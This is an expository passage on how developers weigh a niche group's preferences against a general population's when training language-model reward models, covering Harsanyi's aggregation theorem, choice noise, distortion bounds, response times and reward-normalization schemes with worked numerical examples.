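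One could test that assumption by asking members of the niche group whether going from D to C is a bigger improvement than going from C to B. If lottery utilities measure benefit, members should say yes, since the first step adds 0.6 and the second adds 0.4. If C gives them only 36% of the benefit of B, they should say no. Mongin had earlier proposed an axiom that makes such judgments agree with preferences over lotteries. Fleurbaey and Mongin now think this axiom comes too close to assuming what Harsanyi needed to show. They add that most economists don't count judgments about the size of a preference as preferences.

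Their own argument starts from an old-fashioned utilitarian who has somehow measured everyone's well-being and ranks certain outcomes by its sum. Suppose this person can extend the ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies the expected-utility axioms and the Pareto condition. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking maximizes a weighted sum of lottery utilities. On certain outcomes it must also agree with the sum of well-being. So, writing w_i for person i's well-being and u_i for their lottery utility, there is an increasing function f with

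$$f\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big) = \sum_i a_i\,u_i + c,$$

where each u_i is itself an increasing function of w_i. If outcomes vary continuously and people's interests are diverse enough, this equation has only linear solutions. Each person's lottery utility is then simply their well-being on another scale.

The house question shows why other solutions fail. Suppose again that the niche group's well-being is the square of its lottery utility. A and B each have a total well-being of 1, so the utilitarian is indifferent between them, and a weighted sum matches this only if U_B and U_N have equal weights. Now add a response that gives the niche group a lottery utility of 0.5 and the base population 0, and another that gives the niche group 0 and the base population 0.25. These also tie, each with a total well-being of 0.25, but a weighted sum matches this tie only if U_N has half the weight of U_B, so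 no weighted sum fits both ties.

A critic can still reject the Pareto condition for lotteries. For example, someone who thinks the niche group's members are too cautious for their own good has a reason to overrule their shared preferences about risk. Fleurbaey and Mongin also acknowledge that they haven't shown that everyone should have equal weight. Their argument gives a developer a reason to treat lottery utilities as well-being, but the developer still needs another basis for choosing λ.

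Greaves doubts that there was a precise quantity that Harsanyi failed to capture. Before decision theory, people could say that B was much better for them than C, but the word "well-being" was too vague to settle whether C provided 36% or 60% of the benefit. Greaves therefore thinks Harsanyi was entitled to use lotteries to make the word precise and then ask whether overall good is a sum, and she calls the objection "a semantic storm in a teacup". A developer who agrees may define strength of preference by lotteries, but must then measure it that way and tell people what the numbers mean. This defense covers only the scale for a single person, so it doesn't provide a way to compare strength of preference between two people.

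### Where comparisons could come from

Harsanyi proposed comparing strength of preference between people by imagining ourselves in another person's position, with that person's tastes, and judging how much a change would matter to us there. He thought this could work because people are psychologically alike in basic ways. To choose λ this way, a developer would need judges who can imagine being both an observant Muslim who receives A and a typical member of the public who receives B. Converts may be better at this than most people, but they are few and may not be typical of either group.

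The philosopher John Broome thinks that judgments about overall good already include comparisons between people. Suppose a developer who wants to count the groups equally judges A and C equally good overall. If the developer moves from A to C, the base population loses 0.3 of its units and the niche group gains 0.6 of its own. On Broome's view, the developer has thereby judged that this loss and this gain are the same size. The matching λ is one third, since (2/3)(0.3) = (1/3)(0.6). The weights express the comparison, so the developer doesn't have to make it beforehand.

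But the developer can't then use the comparison to defend the weights. Saying "We chose a weight of one third because the base population's units are worth twice as much" would only restate the choice. The developer needs another reason to judge A and C equally good.

Broome also defends the lottery scale. A person's expected utilities measure how a gain in one possible outcome weighs against a loss in another. By Harsanyi's theorem, they also measure how that person's gains weigh against other people's losses. Broome takes these two uses as a reason to treat the utilities as amounts of good. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) accepts that Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected-utility theory that the original objection ignored, but finds their proposal unconvincing.

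Jacob Nebel, also a philosopher, argues that Harsanyi's conclusion needs no comparisons of well-being. Nebel treats each weight as a constant with units that converts one group's utility into overall value. A spring constant similarly converts extension in meters into force in newtons, without requiring anyone to compare meters with newtons. A developer who accepts this must state the units of U_B and U_N along with λ, and defend particular trade-offs, such as giving users C instead of A.

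### Choice noise as a unit of utility

Developers seldom compare strength of preference between people explicitly, but they do so implicitly when they fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula. The fitted reward gap between two responses is the log-odds that an annotator chooses one over the other. An annotator who picks a favorite 95% of the time gets a gap of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, while one who picks it 73% of the time gets a gap of about 1, even though the two may care equally.

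To see what the labels leave open, write the choice probability as

$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma\big(\eta\,[u(y)-u(z)]\big),$$

where η measures how closely a person's choices follow their utilities. (Many papers call this number β, which here stands for the weight of the KL penalty.) Doubling η and halving every utility produces exactly the same choices. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, point out that even unlimited choice data can't separate the two factors. A developer who reads fitted rewards as utilities on a common scale is assuming that everyone has the same η.

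Suppose the niche group wants B over A as strongly as the base population wants A over B. The base population's annotators work quickly and pick A 73% of the time. The niche group's annotators are scholars who read every answer closely and pick B 95% of the time. With the true utilities, A wins whenever λ is below 0.5. With the fitted rewards, B wins whenever λ is above about 0.25. A developer who sets λ at 0.3 would serve the niche group's preference because its annotators were more careful. If the base population's annotators had been the careful ones, the niche group would have lost influence instead.

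Noise also affects pooled labels. In the earlier example with responses y₁, y₂ and y₃, y₂ has the highest average reward, but pooled training can rank y₁ above it. Shirali and colleagues show that this happens with ordinary noise when all three responses are equally common in the data, and that doubling the noise in everyone's choices puts y₂ correctly above y₁. The extra noise helps because it makes the reward gaps smaller relative to the noise, and the logistic curve is closer to a straight line for small gaps.

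### Whether consistent choices show strong preferences

Consistency probably has some connection to strength of preference. People pay more attention when more is at stake, and they easily overlook small differences. If one annotator picks A over B 95% of the time and C over B 73% of the time, we can reasonably guess that they see a bigger difference in value between A and B than between C and B.

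But consistency also depends on how easy the difference is to see. An annotator might choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one 99% of the time, for a fitted gap of 4.6, without caring much. The same annotator might find it hard to tell which of two answers gives sounder advice about a parent's estate and choose one of them 60% of the time, for a gap of 0.4, even though the estate could matter far more to them.

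Comparisons between groups are less reliable still, because annotators differ in training, pay, fatigue and familiarity with the language. Disagreement within a group also makes its labels look noisy, even if every member has strong preferences.

A developer could defend noise as a fair unit rather than a measure of intensity. One unit would be the strength of preference at which a person chooses the option they prefer 73% of the time, and it would count equally for everyone. Like equalizing the range or variance of utilities, this is a rule for rescaling them, and the developer would have to justify it as one.

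### What anonymous labels leave out

Even if everyone has the same η, a developer can't work out a group's average utility from anonymous comparisons. Consider two populations that choose between y and z with η = 1:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 67.6% of people | prefer y by 1 | prefer z by 1 |
| 32.4% of people | prefer z by 4 | prefer y by 4 |
| Share of labels for y | 50% | 50% |
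| Average utility gap, y minus z | −0.62 | +0.62 |

In Population 1, the larger part picks y 73.1% of the time and the smaller part picks it 1.8% of the time, for a weighted average of 50%. Population 2 is the same with y and z swapped. The labels are identical, but z is better on average in Population 1 and y is better in Population 2. Any method that uses only one anonymous choice per person must treat the two populations alike.

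Halpern and colleagues explain that such pairs exist whenever the function that turns utility gaps into choice probabilities isn't a straight line. If it were, each extra unit of preference would add the same number of percentage points, and we could calculate the average gap from the share of labels. The logistic curve flattens out, so a gap of 4 moves the probability only about twice as far from 50% as a gap of 1.

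The problem remains even if the developer knows which group each annotator belongs to. If the niche group could be either Population 1 or Population 2, the developer can't tell whether U_N is higher for y or z, and no choice of λ can correct for that.

Collecting several answers from each person can help distinguish the two populations. If everyone in Population 1 answered the same question three times independently, 32.0% would pick z every time and 26.4% would pick y every time. In Population 2 these figures would be reversed. Real annotators remember their earlier answers, so a developer would do better to ask each person about different pairs. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to identify the mix of preference types, under certain assumptions about how those preferences are structured. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can also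 work.

### How much average utility the missing information can cost

A developer might still hope to get close to the best average utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how close a training method gets by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility that the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the highest average, and a distortion of 2 means it may achieve only half of it. The paper assumes that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same η.

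Their results concern an average that counts people equally. They also apply to linear mixing if the developer draws each annotator from the niche group with probability λ and from the base population otherwise, because the annotators' average utility is then the mixed score.

If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta/4}{\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12} = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

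The worst case involves a small group with a lot at stake. Let η = 5. Suppose 2.5% of people value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 97.5% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. Every comparison then splits almost exactly 50–50, so the labels don't distinguish a from the rest. Yet a has an average utility of about 0.025, which is about 2.5 times the average of about 0.010 for each of the others. When there are many responses, a method is unlikely to pick a by chance.

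Nash learning, which trains a policy that no rival can beat in pairwise comparisons, achieves this bound. The proof compares the logistic curve with two straight lines. For utility gaps between 0 and 1, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope η/4, and above the line to its value at a gap of 1, which has slope σ(η) − ½. It follows that for any two responses x and y with average utilities Ū(x) and Ū(y),

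$$P(x \succ y) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\eta}{4}\,\bar U(x) - \big(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12\big)\,\bar U(y).$$

The same inequality holds for policies. A Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with every other policy, including the one with the highest average utility, so the left side of the inequality can't be negative. The highest average utility is therefore at most the ratio of the two slopes times the Nash policy's average utility.

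Training on pooled labels has a weaker guarantee. Gölz and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, its distortion is at most the square of the same ratio and, for large η, at least about η.

| η | How often a person picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for pooled labels, no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.66 | 2.75 |
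| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More consistent annotators make the bounds worse, because near-certain choices reveal less about strength.

When the policy must also stay close to a reference model, the distortion of pooled training can grow exponentially in η. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses. Most people like c best and slightly prefer a to b, while a tiny minority likes only b. Nearly all the comparisons in the data involve c, so the rewards for a and b depend mainly on how often each beats c. Because of the minority, b beats c slightly more often than a does, and so b gets the higher reward. The reference model almost never produces c, and the policy must stay close to it, so c remains rare. Training therefore chooses between a and b, and it selects b, although a has a far higher average utility.

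In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (ICLR 2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those the reference model gives. They study the standard procedure when the developer clips rewards, capping extreme values. In a representative case, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to ηB, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the data and its frequency under the reference model. If the frequencies match, the distortion is of order η, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

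A developer therefore has a practical reason to collect comparisons on the reference model's own responses. This matters especially for a niche group, because the developer may be tempted to reuse the group's existing dataset, whose answers came from experts or other models. If some answers appear 20 times as often in that dataset as in the reference model's responses, B is at least 3.

A developer who knows which groups users belong to can aim for a separate guarantee for each group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that takes these memberships into account. It meets the optimal bound for every group on a predefined list at once, even if the groups overlap. Training a separate policy for each group wouldn't work when groups overlap, because a person who belongs to two groups can receive only one policy's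 answers. The error for a group shrinks as the number of annotators from that group grows, so covering small communities requires collecting more data overall.

In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training, the method's distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite that the policy is free to give, that group's distortion approaches 1. The method judges each group by its own best achievable policy, so it avoids comparing strength of preference between groups, but it still relies on a shared η within each group.

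### What response times add

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Echenique and colleagues use this, with the drift-diffusion model, to recover the average that choices alone leave undetermined. In this standard psychological model of quick decisions, evidence builds up in a random walk while a person compares two options. The walk drifts toward the preferred option at a speed v, equal to the utility gap, and the person decides when the total reaches a threshold of +b or −b. More cautious people have higher thresholds. The probability of choosing the preferred option is σ(2bv), so the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with η = 2b. The average decision time is (b/v)·tanh(bv), which falls as the preference gets stronger.

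This is enough to distinguish the two populations in the earlier table. With b = 0.5, choices of y in Population 1 take 43% longer on average than choices of z, because most choices of y come from people who only slightly prefer it. In Population 2, choices of z take longer.

The estimator counts each choice as +1 or −1, multiplies it by a weight that depends on the response time, and averages the results. Very quick choices get large weights. For a known threshold, exactly one smooth weighting function gives the correct average for every mix of preferences. The method estimates the threshold from how rare very quick choices are. The estimated average provably converges to the true average even if each anonymous person makes only one choice. If utilities are linear in known features, the distortion then falls to 1.

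In simulations, the standard fit's error stopped shrinking as data increased, while the response-time estimator's error kept falling. A second test used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the direction of the participants' average preference, the standard fit leveled off at about 0.993 to 0.994, and the response-time estimator reached about 0.998 with 5,000 choices. The improvement is small because the standard fit was already close, and choices about money are much simpler than choices between chatbot answers. Standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times, although doing so would take little effort.

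The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold. A developer with separate data for each group could estimate one threshold per group, which would account for scholars being more careful than other annotators. But the model also assumes that the random part of the evidence is equally large for everyone. If members of one group find the answers harder to judge, their evidence is noisier and their preferences look weaker than they are. Someone who reads slowly or in a second language may also seem to have weak preferences unless the developer subtracts the time spent reading. Using response times therefore replaces the assumption of equal choice noise with assumptions about how people deliberate, which may be more plausible but still amount to a comparison between people.

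### What the Sign Estimator recovers

Aouad and colleagues try to recover the ranking of options by average utility from choices alone. Standard fitting penalizes a reward model more heavily the more confidently it contradicts a label. Their Sign Estimator gives every contradiction the same penalty, so with enough data the reward model matches the majority preference on each pair as far as it can.

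Following the majority gives the correct ranking, which is the ranking by average preference, if preferences are symmetric around the average. Symmetry means that for every person who likes a response more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. If the average gap between two responses is zero, choices then split evenly. If the average gap favors one response, more than half of the choices go to it.

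Standard fitting can fail to recover users' average weights even under symmetry. Suppose half of users give an answer's detail a weight of 2 and its warmth a weight of −1, and the other half give detail 0 and warmth 1. The average weights are 1 for detail and 0 for warmth. The first half have stronger preferences and choose more consistently, so standard fitting underweights their preferences. If differences in detail and warmth between answers are independent and standard normal, the fitted model gives warmth about 23% of the weight it gives detail. With enough data, the Sign Estimator gives warmth no weight.

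The researchers tested the Sign Estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied each simulated person's preferences over 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. The angle between the fitted weights and the true average was 63° with standard fitting and 41° with the Sign Estimator. The fitted model disagreed with the true average on about 12% of pairs with standard fitting and 8% with the Sign Estimator. When the researchers multiplied the variance in people's utilities by 12, these rates were 18.2% and 11.2%. The method's main assumption is that preferences are symmetric, and the simulated preferences were not exactly so, which suggests that it tolerates some departure from that assumption. It also did better than an algorithm that tracks individual users and sorts them into clusters.

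The method needs a lot of data. Its error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many labels.

Symmetry is the main worry for a niche group, because a small community that cares intensely about something the majority slightly opposes makes the distribution lopsided. In the 1-against-5 example, the Sign Estimator picks y, like any rule that follows the majority, although z has the higher mixed score. Aouad and colleagues criticize standard fitting with a similar case, in which 70% of people prefer an option by 1 and 30% oppose it by an arbitrarily large amount. Standard fitting picks the option however strong the opposition is. With only those two alternatives, the Sign Estimator does too, because at least 51% of the labels favor the option.

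A developer could avoid this by applying the estimator to each group separately, since preferences within a community may be closer to symmetric. But the Sign Estimator recovers the direction of a group's average preferences, not their size. For linear rewards, Aouad and colleagues scale the fitted vector of feature weights to length 1. A developer who adds two groups' vectors would therefore be adding vectors of equal length, even if one group cares ten times as much as the other.

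## Normalization schemes and how they change the winner

The Sign Estimator scales each group's feature weights to length 1. This is a simple normalization, a rule that rescales each group's utilities before the developer adds them. A developer can always normalize, because doing so requires no evidence about how much anyone cares. But there are several normalization rules, and for the same utilities, the winning response can depend on which rule the developer uses.

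### Four schemes and one example

Suppose the model can give four responses to a prompt:

| Response | U_B | U_N |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 8 |
| c | 1 | −2 |
| d | 0 | 2 |

The base population likes a and c equally and the niche group prefers a, so c cannot beat a. For the same reason, d cannot beat b. The choice is between a, which the base population prefers by 1, and b, which the niche group prefers by 8.

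The simplest scheme adds the raw scores. It makes sense if both reward models already use the same unit, for instance because the developer accepts choice noise as the common unit. It preserves real differences in how much the groups care. With equal weights, b wins easily. But if someone divides the niche group's scores by 10, which leaves its preferences unchanged, a wins.

Range normalization gives each group's worst response 0 and its best response 1:

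$$\tilde u(x) = \frac{u(x)-\min u}{\max u-\min u}.$$

The niche group's utilities run from −2 to 8, so dividing by that range shrinks its preference for b over a to 8/10 = 0.8, and a wins. This rule is appealing because moving from the worst option to the best counts the same for everyone.

Variance normalization divides each group's utilities by their standard deviation:

$$\tilde u(x) = \frac{u(x)}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \big(u(x)-\bar u\big)^2,$$

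where ū is the group's average utility over the n responses. Every response now affects the scale, not just the best and the worst. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the base population and 3.74 for the niche group. The two preferences become 2.00 and 2.14, and b wins. (Many developers also subtract the average, which shifts every response equally and can't change the winner.)

The developer can also compute the standard deviation over a reference model's responses, weighting each response by how often the model gives it. This ties the scale to answers that come up in practice. Response b wins if the reference model gives response a 70% of the time and the others 10% each, but response a wins if those frequencies are swapped between a and b. When b is rare, the niche group's utilities vary less across the model's responses, so dividing by their standard deviation leaves them larger.

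The scores below are unweighted sums, which rank the responses the same way equal weights would. The last column gives the mixing weight above which b beats a.

| Scheme | a | b | c | d | b wins if λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 1.00 | **8.00** | −1.00 | 2.00 | 0.11 |
| Raw, niche scores divided by 10 | **1.00** | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Range | **1.20** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
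| Variance | 2.00 | **2.14** | 1.47 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Reference model, mostly a | 2.50 | **3.12** | 1.72 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Reference model, mostly b | **2.50** | 2.12 | 1.97 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

At λ = 0.3, adding these raw scores favors the niche group, while the normalization in any other row favors the base population. A published λ therefore means little unless the developer also publishes the normalization.

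### What training pipelines do

Many developers train models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model generates a group of responses, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. How strongly it does so depends on the response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

A developer with several rewards can standardize each one before adding them, or add the raw rewards and standardize only the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the second method as the usual practice. Dividing every total by the same number doesn't change their order, so the second method is the raw-score scheme.

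When rewards are summed without normalization, the one that varies most dominates. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under the raw sum, the model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually wrote simple English instead.

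Their remedy is variance normalization, which divides each reward by its own standard deviation within the group before adding. When Llama was trained this way, GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred its translations to those of the original model 68.8% of the time. When it was trained on raw sums, the figure was 35.6%. In the four-response example, the raw total correlates at 0.996 with the niche group's utilities and at −0.75 with the base population's. After variance normalization, both correlations are 0.31.

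*GDPO* also standardizes each reward separately, then applies the developer's weights. On a tool-use task, this method scored higher on both correctness and format than the usual practice. But Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than another, training often favors the easier one regardless of the weights. If the starting model already satisfies the base population but rarely satisfies the niche group, λ might have the opposite of its intended effect, or none, so the developer needs to test the trained model on each group's preferences.

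Other pipelines vary the details:

- *DARC* (2026) describes a way to choose among candidate responses using several reward models. It standardizes each model's scores over the candidates for that prompt.
- *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) uses a reference model. Before training starts, the developers sample responses from the model as it stands and compute a mean and standard deviation for each reward. They keep these fixed, because statistics computed during training shift as the policy changes.
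- *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which concerns a recommender system, applies range normalization within each group of sampled lists. It then takes a weighted geometric mean instead of a sum, so that a high score on one objective can't easily make up for a low score on another. This resembles weighted Nash welfare with the worst sampled list as the zero point.
- *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) rejects separate scaling. It objects that dividing each reward by its own standard deviation changes the weights the developer chose and can change which response ranks highest.

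Wang and colleagues report that most earlier work on mixing preference objectives adjusts rewards relative to human-written responses, and that some of it standardizes the rewards. Their own method subtracts constants from the rewards. They describe this as putting rewards on a shared scale, but it gives them only a shared zero point. If the developer supplies fixed weights, tripling the niche group's utilities still triples its influence.

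Most of these pipelines balance qualities such as accuracy and format, and a developer can adjust the weights until the output looks right. When a pipeline balances the preferences of two groups of people, the groups disagree about which output looks right, so the developer has to justify the choice of scale.

### The axioms behind range normalization

In economics, relative utilitarianism means range-normalizing everyone's utilities and then adding them. The best-known argument for it starts from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining preferences can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One of these, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires a choice among the available options to depend only on people's preferences among those options.

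In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) apply Arrow's conditions to preferences over lotteries, weakening them mainly to let the collective preference respond to how strongly people prefer one option to another. To measure that strength from preferences alone, we have to see how people rank lotteries involving other options. Dhillon and Mertens prove that the only rule that satisfies their conditions is to scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and add them.

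Peitler and Schlag reach the same rule with simpler conditions. They keep the expected-utility axioms, strong Pareto and anonymity, and point out that Arrow also assumed menu independence, under which removing an option never changes the ranking of those that remain. Adding independence of irrelevant alternatives makes the five conditions inconsistent, so they weaken either that condition or menu independence. The weakened condition applies only to "comparable" options, where each person is indifferent between the option and some lottery over the remaining ones, though the lottery may differ from person to person. This means that no one ranks the option strictly above or strictly below all the others.

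The two-party case shows the idea of the proof. Suppose option e is best for the base population and worst for the niche group, and option f is the reverse. If only e and f are available, the two parties' positions are symmetrical, so an impartial planner must rank the options equally. Adding the real responses, which all lie between each party's best and worst, does not break the tie. By Harsanyi's theorem, the planner maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, and e and f tie only if the two range-normalized utilities have equal weight. Removing e and f then leaves the ranking of the real responses unchanged. The full proof also covers cases where no such options exist, provided there are at least 2n + 4 possible options for n parties, or eight for two parties.

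These conditions rule out variance normalization. In the four-response example, d is comparable, since the niche group would accept a lottery between a and b in its place and the base population already gets 0 from b. Removing d should therefore leave the ranking of a and b alone. Under variance normalization, it changes the winner:

| Responses considered | Range: a | Range: b | Variance: a | Variance: b |
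|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | **1.20** | 1.00 | 2.00 | **2.14** |
| Without c | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.12 | **2.35** |
| Without d | **1.20** | 1.00 | **2.12** | 1.85 |
| All four, plus a copy of b | **1.20** | 1.00 | **2.04** | 1.94 |

Range normalization is also sensitive to which responses are included. Response c is the niche group's only worst response, so removing it shrinks the group's range from 10 to 8 and turns the result into a tie, even though nobody would have chosen c.

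Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, stay closer to Harsanyi by adding one condition to the premises of his theorem. If two people disagree about two lotteries, everyone else is indifferent, and the two preferences are equally strong, then the lotteries must tie in the social ranking. They measure strength by probability. The niche group is indifferent between a and a lottery with a 20% chance of b and an 80% chance of c, so moving from a to b is worth an 80-percentage-point increase in the chance of its best outcome. For the base population, moving from b to a is worth a 100-point increase, so a wins.

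The argument is easy to inspect because it depends almost entirely on the measure of strength. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this measure treats people as if they had equal capacities for well-being "even if they do not", and they present this as an ethical judgment, which a critic can reject while accepting every other premise.

All three results also require equal weights, through anonymity or a similar condition. This means λ = 0.5 if the parties are two groups, or equal weight per person if the parties are individuals. A developer who range-normalizes and then sets λ at 0.2 is using relative utilitarianism's scale without its impartial weights.

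### Available responses or possible responses

A developer who accepts range normalization must still decide which responses define the range. When Peitler and Schlag weaken menu independence, the range covers only the currently available options, but when they weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives instead, it covers every option possible in the setting, available or not.

They recommend normalizing over the available options for bargaining, because a fair share depends on what the parties can achieve and there are some options they would never agree to. They recommend normalizing over the possible options for policymaking, because a planner who makes many decisions over time should make them consistently. They caution that a planner who is free to tailor the context to each case can justify almost any choice.

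A language model seems closer to the policymaking case, since it answers millions of prompts under one policy. But its possible responses are hard to specify. Suppose the model could also respond with an insult to the niche group, and the group values that response at −92 while the base population values it at 0. The niche group's range is now 100, so its preference for b over a counts for only 0.08. To get b, the group would need a mixing weight above 0.93. A worse insult would reduce its influence further. Peitler and Schlag suggest using only the available options when a setting places no natural limits on utilities, and open-ended text is such a setting.

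Most pipelines do neither and instead scale to the responses they sample, which are a random subset of what the model could say. If the model gives c 5% of the time, a group of eight samples leaves it out 66% of the time. When the sample includes a and b, the niche group's preference for b counts for 0.8 if c is also sampled and 1.0 if it isn't. As training makes c rarer, the average drifts towards 1.0, and the niche group gains influence although no one has changed λ. Fixing the scale in advance, as *Quark Medical Alignment* does, prevents this drift.

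Adding a copy of an option can also change the winner. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a forum post that catalogues normalization rules, includes indifference to cloning among the conditions it checks. Range normalization meets this condition because a copy can't extend anyone's range. Variance normalization violates it in the last row of the table, where a second copy of b increases the spread of the niche group's utilities, so normalization shrinks them enough for b to lose.

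Near-copies are common among sampled responses. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model tends to express a few substantive answers in many wordings, and that the number of wordings is little evidence of anyone's preferences. They describe a remedy for reward models, which have the same problem. Each response gets a weight equal to the share of the space of responses that lies closest to it, so near-copies split one weight. A developer could use the same weights to compute a standard deviation. If b and its copy share a weight of one quarter, the original result returns. The developer must still decide when two responses are similar enough to count as copies.

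### The case for variance

Range normalization uses only each party's highest- and lowest-rated responses. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue that this gives some parties far too much influence. They write mainly about a person who must weigh moral theories against each other while unsure which is correct, but they intend the argument to apply to people's utilities too.

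In their example, Sophie has 99% confidence in a version of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% confidence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and she could save her family by lying. Range normalization counts a lie under the absolutist theory as equally bad as ten billion lives of agony under the utilitarian one. She must therefore tell the truth, even if her confidence in the absolutist theory falls to 0.000001%.

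A religious community that sorts answers into permitted and forbidden could have the same advantage over a public with graded preferences. Suppose there are 100 possible answers. The community gives half of them 1 and half 0. The public gives one answer 1, one answer 0, 49 answers 0.55 and 49 answers 0.45. Consider a choice between an answer the public scores 0.55 and one it scores 0.45, where the community permits only the second. Range normalization counts the public's preference as 0.1 and the community's as 1, so the community's choice wins whenever its weight λ exceeds 0.09. Variance normalization counts them as 1.16 and 2, so λ must exceed 0.37.

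The principle of equal say, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call it, is that parties with equal weight should have equal influence. They make this precise in two ways, the first of which is geometric. A party's utilities for n options are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. A party that is indifferent between all options has no influence, and its point lies on the diagonal line where all coordinates are equal. A party's say is the distance from its point to that line. For the niche group in the four-response example, the nearest point on the line is (2, 2, 2, 2), at a distance of √56, or about 7.48. For the base population, it is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 1. These distances are proportional to the standard deviations, so equalizing them amounts to variance normalization.

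The result depends on using Euclidean distance. If distance means the largest difference on any single option, the same argument supports range normalization. If it means the sum of the differences, the argument supports equalizing the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer Euclidean distance because it treats all directions alike, but they admit this is not decisive.

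Their other argument adapts the idea of voting power. Suppose nobody knows how much weight each party will have, and one party receives a tiny amount more. That party expects the decision to improve by its own standard, and variance normalization is the only consistent scale on which this expected improvement is the same for every party. If we count only how often the extra weight changes the decision, and ignore how much the change matters, we get a different rule, which equalizes the average difference between two random options. Variance normalization is the only rule that some version of each argument supports, and the authors tentatively conclude that it is the best.

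For a developer, the weak point is the set of options, because computing a standard deviation requires a weight for every response in it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the decision-maker's prior probabilities as weights. The obvious choice for a developer is the reference model's probabilities, but the first table shows that changing the reference model can change the winner. The argument for equal say doesn't determine which reference model to use.

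### When a question matters more to one group

The main objection to both rules is that they assume the groups have the same amount at stake, measured by range or by spread, and this is often false.

The assumption is easiest to see with two responses. In the earlier 1-against-5 example, range normalization turns both groups' preferences into 1, and variance normalization turns both into 2. The weighted sum therefore becomes a weighted vote, in which the group with more weight always wins, whether the niche group's preference is 5 units or 5,000.

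An example that Peitler and Schlag take from the economist David Pearce shows how bad this can be. Four children get 1,001 toys each under plan x and 1,000 under plan y, but y would also cure a fifth child's fatal illness. If the range covers only x and y, each child's preference counts for 1, and x wins by four to one. If the range also covers possible plans under which one of the other children dies, the extra toy counts for almost nothing, and y wins. Scaling to a wider set of options therefore partly answers the objection.

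The distortion results described earlier use a milder assumption that doesn't have this consequence. Everyone's utilities must lie between 0 and 1, but nobody has to use the whole range, so a response that 2.5% of people value at 1 could have a higher average utility than responses that the rest value at 0.01. Range normalization would raise 0.01 to 1, and the small group's favorite would lose by 0.025 to 0.975.

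The same problem arises across prompts in training. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) considers a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the model succeeds with probability p, dividing by the standard deviation gives a small improvement a weight of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

This factor is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.99 or p = 0.01, so very easy and very hard prompts count for more. Liu and colleagues note that some developers, including those of DeepSeek-V3.2, have dropped the division for this reason. The effect is worse for a group that hardly cares about a prompt, because its reward model's scores differ only by noise, and normalization amplifies that noise until it looks like a firm preference.

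*Qwen-Planner-Agent* limits this kind of stretching by setting a minimum divisor in the part of training that refines efficiency. A developer could set such a minimum for each group, but deciding how small a spread counts as indifference requires a judgment about the size of the group's preferences, which normalization was supposed to make unnecessary.

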